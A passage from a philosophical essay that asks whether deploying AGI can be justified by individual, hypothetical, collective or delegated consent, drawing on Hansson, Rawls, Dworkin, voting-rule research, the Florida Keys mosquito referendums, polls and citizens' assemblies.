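Hansson applied the same rule to ordinary life in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. You could veto my driving in your town, and I could veto your coal fire because its smoke might harm my lungs. The result would be what he called "a society of stalemates". An encyclopedia entry, *Risk Ethics*, adds that a few neighbours could block a factory that everyone else depends on.

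Requiring unanimous agreement can also harm people without their consent. If nobody may burn coal until everyone agrees, some people will be cold, and they haven't agreed to that. When every option carries risk, requiring everyone's consent gives no way to choose between them. In practice it favours leaving things as they are, and that preference needs a separate justification. Critics of AGI can distinguish endangering people from failing to save them, but that argument does not depend on consent.

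### Whether the rule would have forbidden electricity

If premise 3 requires everyone's agreement, it seems to forbid too much, because the same rule that forbids AGI would have forbidden early power lines and the oral polio vaccine. Early power lines exposed people who had never ordered electricity to fires and shocks, and the companies did not ask every passer-by. Doctors usually ask the patient or a parent before vaccinating, but the oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to other people, and on rare occasions it regains the power to paralyse. Health authorities did not ask all those other people, and the vaccine has brought the world close to eradicating polio.

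A critic can answer that AGI differs from earlier technologies. In a Vox article (2024, "Objection 1"), Sigal Samuel granted that a few inventors introduced the printing press and the telegraph without asking anyone, but replied that consulting large numbers of people was hard before such inventions existed, and that neither threatened to wipe out humanity. Samuel noted that for the few technologies that do pose that threat, countries have tried to set up global oversight, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) similarly argues that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation, and calls for democratic approval.

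Irreversibility distinguishes AGI from electricity better than scale alone or the lack of an exit, as it did for the precautionary principle. Electricity also affects nearly everyone, and a family that refuses a connection still walks under the wires and has to earn a living in an economy that runs on them. Many health authorities have switched to a polio vaccine made from killed virus, but if AGI caused extinction, nobody could undo it.

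This is a good reason to set a stricter test for AGI than for electricity, but it doesn't show that the test should be unanimity. Samuel's own precedents suggest otherwise, since governments negotiated both treaties without asking every citizen, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the nuclear one. Neither treaty would exist if it had needed everyone's agreement. Anyone who relies on these examples has replaced individual consent with a decision by governments or peoples. Häggström does this openly, asking for democratic consent from the population at large, and Jukka Varelius has examined whether people can give informed consent as a group.

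Yampolskiy could instead welcome the veto, because he wants nobody to deploy AGI. But if someone is certain to refuse, requiring everyone's consent amounts to banning anything that puts everyone at risk. To justify that ban for AGI and not for the polio vaccine, he would have to appeal to how dangerous AGI is, which the number of refusals doesn't measure.

### Wong on consenting to a changed climate

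According to Häggström, the closest comparison in the literature is perhaps geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Everyone shares the same atmosphere, so nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a well-known set of proposals for governing such work, researchers should nevertheless notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

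In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, considered three forms that consent to geoengineering could take. Explicit consent is the kind a patient gives by signing a form. Implied consent, a kind of tacit consent, is inferred from what people do or from what they have accepted in a similar case. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions.

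Wong concluded that getting explicit consent from everyone is practically impossible, for reasons like those above. He also doubted that such consent could be informed when the effects are deeply uncertain, or voluntary when people cannot opt out.

Implied consent avoids the need to ask. If people already accept a technology with a certain level of risk, a planner might infer that they would accept geoengineering at the same level. The planner needs an objective way to show that the two risks are alike, which is difficult even with good statistics and perhaps impossible without known probabilities. The inference also assumes that people who accept a risk in one setting, such as a market, would accept it in another. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who pioneered such comparisons in 1969, estimated that people tolerate risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than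 when other people impose them, so two risks of the same size may not be equally acceptable. Wong added that the method lets whoever measures the risks make the decision, since experts could declare that the public consents without consulting it.

Wong did not reject any of the three forms of consent or choose between them. He argued that people who demand explicit consent usually assume, without argument, that democratic decisions are legitimate only if everyone subject to them takes part. Someone who prefers government by elected representatives might find hypothetical consent to those institutions sufficient. Wong therefore argued that people may be able to consent to geoengineering even if they cannot decide on it directly.

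He suggested that anyone who wants a consent requirement can proceed in two ways. One is to defend an ideal of politics and derive the right form of consent from it, which gives a clear answer that people with other ideals will reject. The other is to start with the particular technology and the political beliefs of the people it affects. This is more flexible, but it gives no obvious way to decide when those people disagree about politics, and AGI would affect everyone.

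Critics of AI companies can resist Wong's conclusion. He distinguished wanting consent to make a decision politically legitimate from wanting it to justify exposing a particular person to harm. His paper is mainly about legitimacy, while the consent argument is mainly about exposure to harm. For example, a parliament may have the right to decide on a sulphate programme and still owe something to a farmer whose rains fail because of it.

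Geoengineering is also the easier case in some ways. Sulphate particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so a government that disliked the results could stop spraying, though the sudden warming afterwards might do great damage. A government would probably run the programme, and voters can remove a government. AGI's developers are private and answer to customers and investors. AGI also has users, so its defenders can argue that people consent by using it, which nobody can argue about sulphate particles.

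### Whether using a chatbot means agreeing to AGI

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Some people take figures like this as proof that the public has consented to what AI companies are doing. On this view, nobody needs to ask 8 billion people for consent, because people give it by using the products.

John Locke made a similar claim about governments in 1689, that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even by travelling freely on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume asked whether a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave. He thought you might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep freely accepts the captain's authority by staying, when he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

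Hume did not deny that conduct can express agreement. A man who boards a ship with a ticket has accepted the captain's authority for that voyage. In 1976 the American philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday and asks for objections, those who say nothing have agreed, because they know what their silence will mean, they have time to speak, and they can object easily and without much risk to themselves. Nobody told the first users of ChatGPT that signing up would count as agreeing to AGI, so their use of it does not show that they consented.

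Samuel made several objections to treating use as consent. Many users know little about the downsides of these systems, such as the energy they consume. Others use them under pressure. Samuel is on the social network X only because it is considered important for journalists, and many young people in one survey wished social media had never been invented but felt they had to take part. Above all, someone can like a particular AI product without agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

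Workers can face strong pressure to use AI without being ordered to. Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI* describes Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who opposed AI because of its environmental impact but had to produce around 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged her to write them with ChatGPT without quite requiring it, but the workload made it hard to avoid. She would look the same as an enthusiast in a company's usage figures.

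Under such pressure, use can also be a misleading sign of agreement when each user is choosing sensibly. If nine of ten translators competing for the same work use AI to work twice as fast, the tenth will lose clients unless she uses it too. All ten might prefer that none used it, but a researcher who watched only their behaviour would count them all as willing users.

Other people use AI without such pressure, like a parent who asks a chatbot for a shopping list, or a subscriber who renews every month and presumably thinks the service worth the money. They have agreed to a service on certain terms, and it would be condescending to deny that this is consent to something. Hansson thought informed consent might apply to this sort of dealing between a company and its customers. Their use is also evidence that the products are worth something to them, which critics who talk as if nobody wanted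 AI should take into account.

But their agreement covers only the service they signed up for, which is much less than AGI. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, told Dazed that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". Asking for a shopping list is not specific consent to AGI, and closing an account cancels only the subscription.

A company could try to fix this by adding a box to its sign-up page that reads "I agree to the development and deployment of AGI". Most people would probably tick it without reading it carefully. Even if they did read it carefully, they could agree only for themselves. Suppose 2 billion people use chatbots and all of them sincerely agree. The other 6 billion, perhaps including the bookkeeper, have done nothing that anyone could interpret as agreement, and they most resemble Hume's sleeper.

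### What people might accept without knowing who they will be

A developer might argue that people who have not agreed to AGI would agree to it under fair conditions. The best-known account of such conditions comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about the world but not whether they will be rich or talented, or what they will value in life. Rawls thought they would choose fair rules because none of them could favour their own position.

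Rawls did not design the veil for decisions about single technologies, but it might apply to them. A chooser could turn out to be a man dying of motor neurone disease, the bookkeeper or a shareholder in an AI company, and so would have to consider what AGI means for all three. Suppose their lives would go as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Dying man | Bookkeeper | Shareholder | Average |
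|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| AGI goes well | 9 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| AGI ends in catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rawls argued that people behind the veil should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result without AGI is 1 and the worst with it is 0, so they would refuse AGI however unlikely the catastrophe was.

The economist John Harsanyi thought they should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected value. If the probability of catastrophe is p, AGI is then worth 8(1 − p) on average. This is more than 5 whenever p is below 37.5%, so Harsanyi's choosers would accept risks of catastrophe that most people would find horrifying.

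In 1975, Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls replied that he had never meant it for everyday choices. He thought it reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, when some options could turn out intolerably, and when people care little about gaining more than the minimum they can already secure. The first two conditions fit AGI quite well, but the last does not fit the dying man, who stands to gain almost everything that matters to him.

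Maximin also protects people less than it appears to. If the dying man's life without AGI rated 0 instead of 1, the worst outcomes of deploying and refusing would be equal, and the rule would give no reason to refuse. If his life rated below 0 because he was in terrible pain, the rule would favor deployment even if catastrophe were almost certain.

Deep uncertainty also makes Harsanyi's rule hard to apply, because nobody knows p. A chooser who treats both outcomes as equally likely values AGI at 4 and refuses. Another who trusts an estimate of 10% for p values it at 7.2 and accepts. Choosers behind the veil don't know who they are, but they have the same poor evidence about AGI that everyone has now, so the veil doesn't settle which of them is right.

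Hansson concluded in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that we cannot assume everyone behind the veil of ignorance would follow the same rule. If a theorist gives them all the same rule, their agreement follows from that rule and adds no support for it. Saying that people would consent to deploying AGI therefore means little more than that the speaker's preferred rule recommends it.

People also disagree about what makes a life good, and Wong doubted that any fair starting point could accommodate all their views on geoengineering. The difficulty seems greater for AGI. In the table, the bookkeeper loses one point if AGI goes well. That might be about right if she values her work mainly for the income. But if she thinks useful work is a large part of a good life, AGI could take away most of what she has. Choosers who do not know their own values cannot tell which number to use.

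### Dworkin's painting

Suppose these difficulties were solved, and everyone behind the veil would accept AGI. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that this kind of agreement still binds nobody. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". Imagine you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you did not know its value, and on Tuesday you learn it is worth far more. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that you would have accepted on Monday. If you had actually sold it on Monday, the buyer would have a claim to it, even though the bargain was bad for you.

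The bookkeeper is in a similar position. Behind the veil of ignorance, she might have accepted AGI because she had a chance of being the dying man or the shareholder. But she never actually agreed to it, and she now knows that she is neither.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defended hypothetical consent against this objection. A defender can concede that hypothetical agreements do not bind people as signatures do, but argue that they show a rule is fair enough for people to have good reason to accept it. Wong saw a difficulty with this too, because if the fairness of the imagined conditions justifies the rule, a developer could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out.

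So the veil is a test of the terms on which a developer deploys AGI. Choosers who might turn out to be the bookkeeper would probably insist on support for people who lose their work, much as Hansson's fair system of risk-taking requires that the bookkeeper get a fair share of the benefits. A company that offered no such support would find it hard to claim that the choosers would have agreed.

Doctors act on hypothetical consent when they treat unconscious patients, but the bookkeeper can answer for herself. If she says no to AGI, a developer can try to persuade her she is mistaken, but it cannot count her as having agreed.

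## Whether a collective decision can replace individual consent

If most people in a world vote chose to deploy AGI, a developer might say that the result binds those who voted no, much as an election binds people who voted for the losing side. The developer would be appealing to collective consent, which is agreement that a group gives through a procedure and that counts as binding on members who disagree.

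### How a vote binds the people who lose it

One explanation is that individuals agreed earlier to how the group would make decisions. Locke argued that people who agree to form a political society also agree to accept what its majority decides, because a society that waited for unanimity could hardly do anything. Some groups work like this. A woman who buys shares in a company knows that other shareholders may outvote her on a takeover, and she can sell if she dislikes that risk. Her consent to the takeover is indirect, since it comes only from her consent to the voting rule.

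Nobody agreed to such terms as a condition of belonging to humanity, and the bookkeeper cannot leave by selling shares. A better explanation for her case doesn't rely on an earlier agreement. People who share a problem sometimes need a single decision but disagree about what it should be, and a vote that counts everyone equally is a fair way to settle it. Someone who defies the result treats her own judgment as worth more than other people's. The bookkeeper may well therefore have a duty to put up with a decision she voted against. But that duty comes from fairness, so it would be misleading to tell her she has consented.

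Häggström insists that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they continue. This would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition had been met. Wong thought group consent could be a welcome addition to the debate on geoengineering, but noted that philosophers still disagree about what justifies it.

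Hansson objected that requiring consent gives each person a veto, which makes no sense for large groups. In 2008 the philosopher Jukka Varelius replied that a veto is sometimes right even in a group decision, and that otherwise a person's share of the power should depend on how much she has at stake. It would be odd, for example, to let a landowner veto the use of a field that means nothing to him if other people could survive only by using it. Varelius's approach works well when one side has much more to lose. But with AGI, a bookkeeper could claim a veto, arguing that deployment might kill her, and a man with motor neurone disease could claim one too, arguing that refusing it will kill him.

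### Ten voters and four policies

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) treat collective consent as a mathematical problem. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones she finds acceptable. A rule then turns these ballots into a list of options that have society's consent. The list can include all, some or none of the options, and somebody else later chooses from it.

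The paper gives three reasons for leaving an option off the list. Too few voters may accept it (the principle of sufficient support). It may burden a united minority disproportionately (minority protection). Or a decisively better option may be available, as when everyone accepts another option but some people reject this one.

Here is an invented example with ten voters.

| Policy | Seven enthusiasts | One doubter | Two objectors | Voters who accept it |
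|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release AGI to everyone | 1st, accept | 4th, reject | 4th, reject | 7 |
| Release it in stages, with outside monitors | 2nd, accept | 3rd, accept | 3rd, reject | 8 |
| Test it on volunteers in a closed setting | 3rd, accept | 2nd, accept | 2nd, accept | 10 |
| Build only narrow systems | 4th, reject | 1st, accept | 1st, accept | 3 |

The requirement of sufficient support, set at half the voters, rules out only the policy of building narrow systems. A simple majority rule has no further requirement, so it would permit full release, which 70% of the voters accept.

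For minority protection, Dong and colleagues favour a rule they call the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. Suppose that s voters all reject an option, that a voters accept it, and that b is the fraction of the options that all s voters rank above it. They can block it if

s / a > 1 − b.

The doubter and the two objectors reject full release and rank three of the four policies above it. Their s/a is 3/7, or 43%, which exceeds the 1 − b of 25%, so they can block it. Only the two objectors reject staged release, and they rank two of the four policies above it. Their s/a is 2/8, or 25%, which is below the 1 − b of 50%, so they cannot block it.

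Staged release therefore survives the veto, but the third principle removes it because two of the ten voters reject it, while all ten accept the closed test. Society consents only to the closed test, which in this case also has each voter's individual consent.

### What the rule can and cannot guarantee

Dong and colleagues proved that a rule which judges each option separately, and meets a few basic conditions such as treating all voters alike, must be a simple threshold. A majority threshold is easy to understand, but it gives a minority no power to block anything. A rule based only on minority vetoes can let through options that most voters don't accept. In each of nine surveys about real political elections, one such rule let through at least one candidate whom fewer than half the voters accepted. In the median survey, the least accepted candidate it let through was accepted by 4% of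 voters.

The rule in the example avoids both faults. An option passes only if at least half the voters accept it, and a minority of s out of n voters can block a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. The researchers proved that adding the third principle preserves both guarantees, so the three principles are compatible.

However, this rule may permit nothing. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if a rule lets every group of s out of n voters exclude more than a fraction s/n of the options, it will sometimes exclude them all. The rule discussed here exceeds that limit. Suppose the only options are to deploy AGI or not to deploy it, and 60% of voters accept only the first while 40% accept only the second. The 40% can block deployment, because 40/60 is more than one half, and the 60% can block non-deployment even more easily. Society then consents to neither, although one of them has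 to happen. Whether companies can release AGI depends on whether the law requires permission or allows anything nobody has forbidden.

The outcome also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone added four even more reckless policies to the example, and the three opponents ranked them all below full release. The opponents would then prefer only three of the eight policies to full release, so they would need 62.5% to block it and would still have 43%. The closed test would displace full release anyway, but only because everyone happens to accept the closed test. A company that wrote the ballot could protect its preferred policy by adding worse ones.

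The paper assumes that voters report honestly, though people who understood the rule would have reasons to exaggerate their objections. It also says that readers can substitute "approval" for "consent" without misinterpreting it. That seems right, because although the rule treats losing voters better than bare majority rule does, people who reject a policy it permits have not consented to that policy.

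In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use the same branch of mathematics to ask which decisions in making an AI system the public should share in. This question comes before the one Dong and colleagues address, which takes the voters and options as given. Their list of decisions starts with whether to develop and deploy the system at all, and includes the choice of training data and the goals the system is trained towards. Bachmann and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say, if necessary through expert intermediaries such as civil society groups.

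They also think people should decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But somebody has to choose the council. A voting rule cannot do this by itself, because it needs a list of voters to produce a result.

### Who would have a vote

The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If every American voted and 60% approved deploying AGI, the winning side would be about 2.5% of humanity. The bookkeeper would have no vote, although the decision would affect her as much as it would affect most Americans.

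According to the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for, since people without a say are subject to forces they can hardly control. He adds that it often conflicts with the standard view of who should be included in political decisions. For instance, a Belgian who lives just across the border from a French reactor can't vote on French nuclear power because they aren't a French citizen.

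The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that a consistent version would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then cannot be used to draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

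This objection is serious when a town is deciding where to put its car parks. It has much less force against a vote on AGI, because premise 1 of the consent argument is that deployment exposes everyone to its effects. Anyone who accepts premise 1 and the all-affected principle should want a world electorate, however hard it would be to organise.

Even if everyone affected by AGI could vote on deploying it, they might not deserve equal votes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a disagreement over whether to give everyone affected an equal chance to take part or to give more influence to those with more at stake. The paper finds that the second view fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. But someone would have to measure the stakes before the vote, which for AGI means estimating effects that nobody can predict. Equal votes ignore differences in stakes,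 but they avoid letting whoever makes the estimates decide how much influence each person gets.

Children have as much at stake as anyone and will live with the result for longer than most voters. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, as they already consent to their medical treatment. But while a doctor can usually tell when a parent is ignoring a child's interests, nobody could tell whether a father voted against AGI to protect his daughter's future or his own job.

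People who do not yet exist can't vote, and it is doubtful that the idea of consent applies to them. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argued that the debate over whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is "mired in philosophical confusion", and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. If he is right, future people's consent probably gives no reason to restrict AGI either. Voters can still consider future people's interests, and a country can appoint someone to speak for them, but neither amounts to their consent.

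### Two votes on the same mosquitoes

A dispute in the Florida Keys shows how much can depend on who votes. The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes there to reduce a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The males' offspring would die before they could breed. In November 2016, local people voted on the plan in two separate ballots.

Oxitec planned a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,500 people in Monroe County, Florida. One ballot asked Key Haven's voters whether they favoured holding the trial there, and another asked voters throughout the county whether they favoured a trial in the county. The Key Haven question, quoted in ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*, mentioned the diseases the trial was meant to fight but no possible risks. CBS Miami's *GMO Mosquito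 Release Favored In The Florida Keys* reported that about 58% of the county's voters said yes, while Key Haven's voters rejected the trial by 65% to 35%.

Neither result was binding. The decision belonged to the five board members of the local mosquito control district, most of whom had promised to follow the public vote, according to Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial*. Because the two results were opposite, that promise did not settle how they should vote. They approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, as Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reported, but moved the trial elsewhere in the Keys.

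The trial then stalled while responsibility for it passed from one federal agency to another, and Oxitec replaced the mosquito with a new version. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial* records a public workshop, an online question session and a 4–1 board vote in favour in August 2020, but no second referendum. Releases began in 2021 and ended in 2024. The 2016 vote was therefore about a mosquito that Oxitec never released in the Keys. AI companies replace their models much faster, so a vote on one system could be out of date within months.

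*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* suggests that one could see the episode as a model of fair democratic decision-making, because Key Haven did not have to accept a risk it had rejected and Oxitec found places with less opposition. Critics it cites object that three federal agencies claimed authority in turn, that it is unclear what two of them did with more than 3,000 public comments, and that heavy lobbying by Oxitec and environmental groups may have distorted the votes.

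Even on the favourable view, the solution depended on geography. The board could respect Key Haven's refusal and still hold a trial elsewhere because these mosquitoes fly only a few hundred yards in their lives. If Portugal voted against AGI and the rest of the world voted for it, nobody could deploy it anywhere without affecting the bookkeeper.

### How large a majority an irreversible choice needs

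A narrow majority seems good enough to elect a government partly because voters who regret their choice can remove it at the next election. They might not be able to reverse a decision to deploy AGI.

Repeated votes make the problem worse. Suppose the world votes every year on whether to deploy AGI and, because opinion fluctuates, each vote independently has a 10% chance of passing. The chance of at least one yes within twenty years is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. If nobody can undo deployment, one yes is enough. Requiring a yes in two consecutive years would lower the chance of deployment to about 16%.

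The usual remedy is to require more than a simple majority, as many countries do for constitutional changes. On a yes-or-no question, the rule from the worked example would already require two thirds in favour, since more than a third could block the proposal. When there are more options, the rule generally guarantees only that half the voters accept whatever passes. Dong and colleagues can raise that to two thirds by tripling the veto of every minority, but it is not yet known whether a more natural rule can do the same.

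The dying man could reply that refusing to deploy AGI is irreversible too, because he will not be alive for the next vote. He is right, and if AGI turned out to be safe and able to cure diseases, more people would die under a rule that required a larger majority to deploy it. But the survivors can reverse a mistaken refusal, while in the worst case nobody could reverse a mistaken deployment. This supports requiring more than 51%, though it doesn't settle whether the threshold should be 60% or 90%.

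### Whether voters can judge what experts cannot predict

A defender of voting can argue that crowds are often wiser than their members. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with a right answer. If each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of n voters (an odd number) is right is the sum of

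C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%.

The theorem also implies that a majority can be less reliable than its individual members. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. So a large electorate helps only if its members are better than a coin toss at judging whether AGI is safe. There is little reason to expect that when experts cannot give reliable odds. Voters might do worse than a coin toss if they shared a misleading impression, for instance that a system must be safe because the chatbot they use is polite.

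The voters would not be independent either. If all 101 took their opinion from the same broadcaster, the majority would be right exactly as often as the broadcaster.

Requiring more than a simple majority gives some protection against approving a dangerous system. Suppose AGI is dangerous and each of the 101 voters has a 60% chance of believing it safe. A simple majority would approve it about 98% of the time, but a two-thirds majority would do so only about 8% of the time. If AGI were safe and each voter had a 60% chance of recognising that, the two-thirds rule would still reject it about 92% of the time. Someone who thinks approving a dangerous system is much worse than rejecting a safe one may accept that trade-off.

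Condorcet's theorem concerns how likely a majority is to be right, but being probably right does not give a majority anyone's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medicine moved during the twentieth century from trusting doctors' decisions to putting patients in charge of their own care. A patient may now refuse an operation even if 101 surgeons correctly tell her it would help.

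However, part of the question about AGI has no right answer for a majority to find. People know better than any engineer whether they want machines to do most intellectual work. Even if voters can't judge the risk themselves, they could also decide how much risk is worth taking, or how cautious to be when nobody can estimate it. For example, they could choose to wait until somebody can predict AGI's effects.

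### Polls and "strong public buy-in"

A statement published in October 2025 took roughly this approach. Organised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI.

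Requiring both conditions is sensible, because the public would then be judging a system that scientists thought they understood. But the statement leaves out how to measure buy-in, what level would count as strong, and whether "the public" means Americans or everybody. It also covers only superintelligence, so a company could deploy AGI that matched human ability without breaching the statement.

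That month the institute also published the survey of 2,000 American adults that produced the 64% figure mentioned earlier. The figure includes both people who want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable and people who never want it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In September 2023 YouGov had surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which also favours tighter control of AI. In that survey, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, and 16% disagreed. Both sponsors wanted answers like these, and both surveys covered only the United States, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such wide margins.

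Other polling is more favorable to AI. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* cites figures showing that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and that for most uses more people think AI helps than hurts. Americans also expect AI to make society worse. These answers are compatible, since someone can find AI useful and still dislike the effects of many people using it.

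Even a poll showing majority support would not be consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient just because 64% of patients in a survey said they would have the operation. The 2,000 people polled were giving opinions. They had no reason to think they were granting permission, and no authority to grant it for anyone else. Many may also have been thinking about the subject for the first time. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes, Key West* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that, after a dengue outbreak there and despite publicity, only half of the community had heard of the plan to release modified mosquitoes. Half of those who had heard of it supported it.

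Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than at showing that it has been given. If most people in a reasonable sample say they do not want superintelligence yet, a company can hardly claim that the public has agreed to it.

### Assemblies without authority

A citizens' assembly is meant to overcome the public's lack of information. The organisers choose members at random so that the group resembles the population, and give them time to hear from experts and debate. Belgium held one in early 2024, in which 60 residents spent three weekends discussing European policy on AI. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi and Berjon (2026) propose "collective consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data, partly because information about one person often affects others.

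The political scientist Henry Farrell criticises the enthusiasm for such bodies in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han. His example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. OpenAI suggested questions such as when a system should criticise public figures, and did not intend the answers to be binding. Farrell points out that OpenAI did not list questions central to its profits, including who decides on releasing new versions.

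Farrell takes the deeper objection from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. An assembly that resembles the public can indicate what the public might think, but the public has not authorised it to decide anything and cannot hold it to account afterwards. Farrell calls the result "democracy without the politics". He accepts that many organisers of these assemblies are sincere.

If Farrell is right, an assembly of 60 people that approved AGI would not have given anyone else's consent. This is a good objection to replacing a public decision with an assembly, but an assembly can still help prepare for one by giving voters a considered opinion to debate. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent several months considering the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban.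 A similar process for AGI would meet Farrell's objection within one country, but it would leave out the bookkeeper if that country was not hers.

### Masley's mosque

Masley worries about the opposite danger, that majorities will control too much. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but the majority votes against it because they believe Islam is a false religion. Masley calls this homogenizing democracy. He prefers pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control of their government without forcing each other to live the same way. By his reasoning, if half the population hates chatbots and a quarter likes them, the half that hates them should not be able to ban them.

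The rule that Dong and colleagues favour would not help the Muslims, because it lets a minority block a policy it hates but not obtain permission for something that most people reject. It would not help the dying man either if most voters opposed AGI. The rule favours people who want to stop things, so it suits the bookkeeper better than the dying man.

Masley's argument works well for products people can avoid. A Catholic can walk past a mosque, and someone who dislikes chatbots can mostly avoid them, even though some employers pressure people to use them. If premise 1 is true, AGI is different, because the dying man can't have it without exposing the bookkeeper to its effects. Masley accepts such exceptions. He thinks people should have democratic control over extreme risks from AI, just as they should over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. He has no interest in the Taliban's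 opinion of current chatbots, but says he would return to the question if AI came to run all of society.

A critic could therefore agree with Masley about chatbots and still demand a vote on AGI. This distinction is hard to apply because the same company sells both, and a routine update may turn a chatbot into AGI. Somebody has to decide when a new system is no longer an ordinary product, and a developer with customers waiting has a reason to say it still is one.

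## Whether representatives, regulators or companies can decide for everyone

Most people never vote on a particular technology. Officials decide which drugs a pharmacist may sell and which aircraft may carry passengers, and few travellers complain that they weren't consulted. A defender of AGI might hope for a similar delegated decision, meaning one that a person or body makes for a group that has authorised it to do so.

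Suppose a woman who expects to spend a month in hospital signs a form that lets her brother manage her savings. The form authorises him to act within a defined scope, so he may pay her gas bill but not sell her house. He is competent, at least to read a bank statement. He is accountable because she can make him explain what he spent and sue him if he stole any of her money. She can also revoke the arrangement by ringing the bank.

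A stranger who took over the account without asking would have no such authority, even if he invested the money better than the brother. The brother would have it even if he were bad with money, though she would then be wise to revoke it soon.

Drug regulators come fairly close to meeting these conditions, though no public body meets them as neatly as the brother does. An elected legislature sets up the regulator, defines what it may decide, and can change the law. The regulator employs people who can interpret clinical trials, and courts can overturn its decisions.

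Locke thought that governments hold their power in trust from the people. He also thought that nobody can hand over a power they never had, and that a legislature may not pass its lawmaking power on to someone else. If he was right, American voters cannot authorise anyone to risk the life of a bookkeeper in Lisbon, because they don't have that power themselves. Nor could a legislature give an AI company the power to make the rules for everyone.

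### Raz on following people who know better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave competence a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an official normally has authority over a person if following the official's instructions would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than using her own judgment would. For example, a patient has reason to avoid dangerous drugs, but would soon make a mistake if she had to judge each one from the trial data. She does better to accept the regulator's ban, even on a drug that looks safe to her.

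Raz compared authorities to arbitrators. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect her to decide it on its merits and ignore her own interests. Once she has ruled, they should follow the ruling rather than weigh it as one more opinion, since otherwise there was little point in asking her.

An AI company's engineers know far more about its models than the bookkeeper does, and the company might claim this kind of authority over the public on that basis. But the engineers don't know how much she would mind losing her work, and unlike an arbitrator, the company has its own interest in the answer. It would also need evidence that its judgments about AGI's effects are reliable, and nobody has a track record of predicting those effects.

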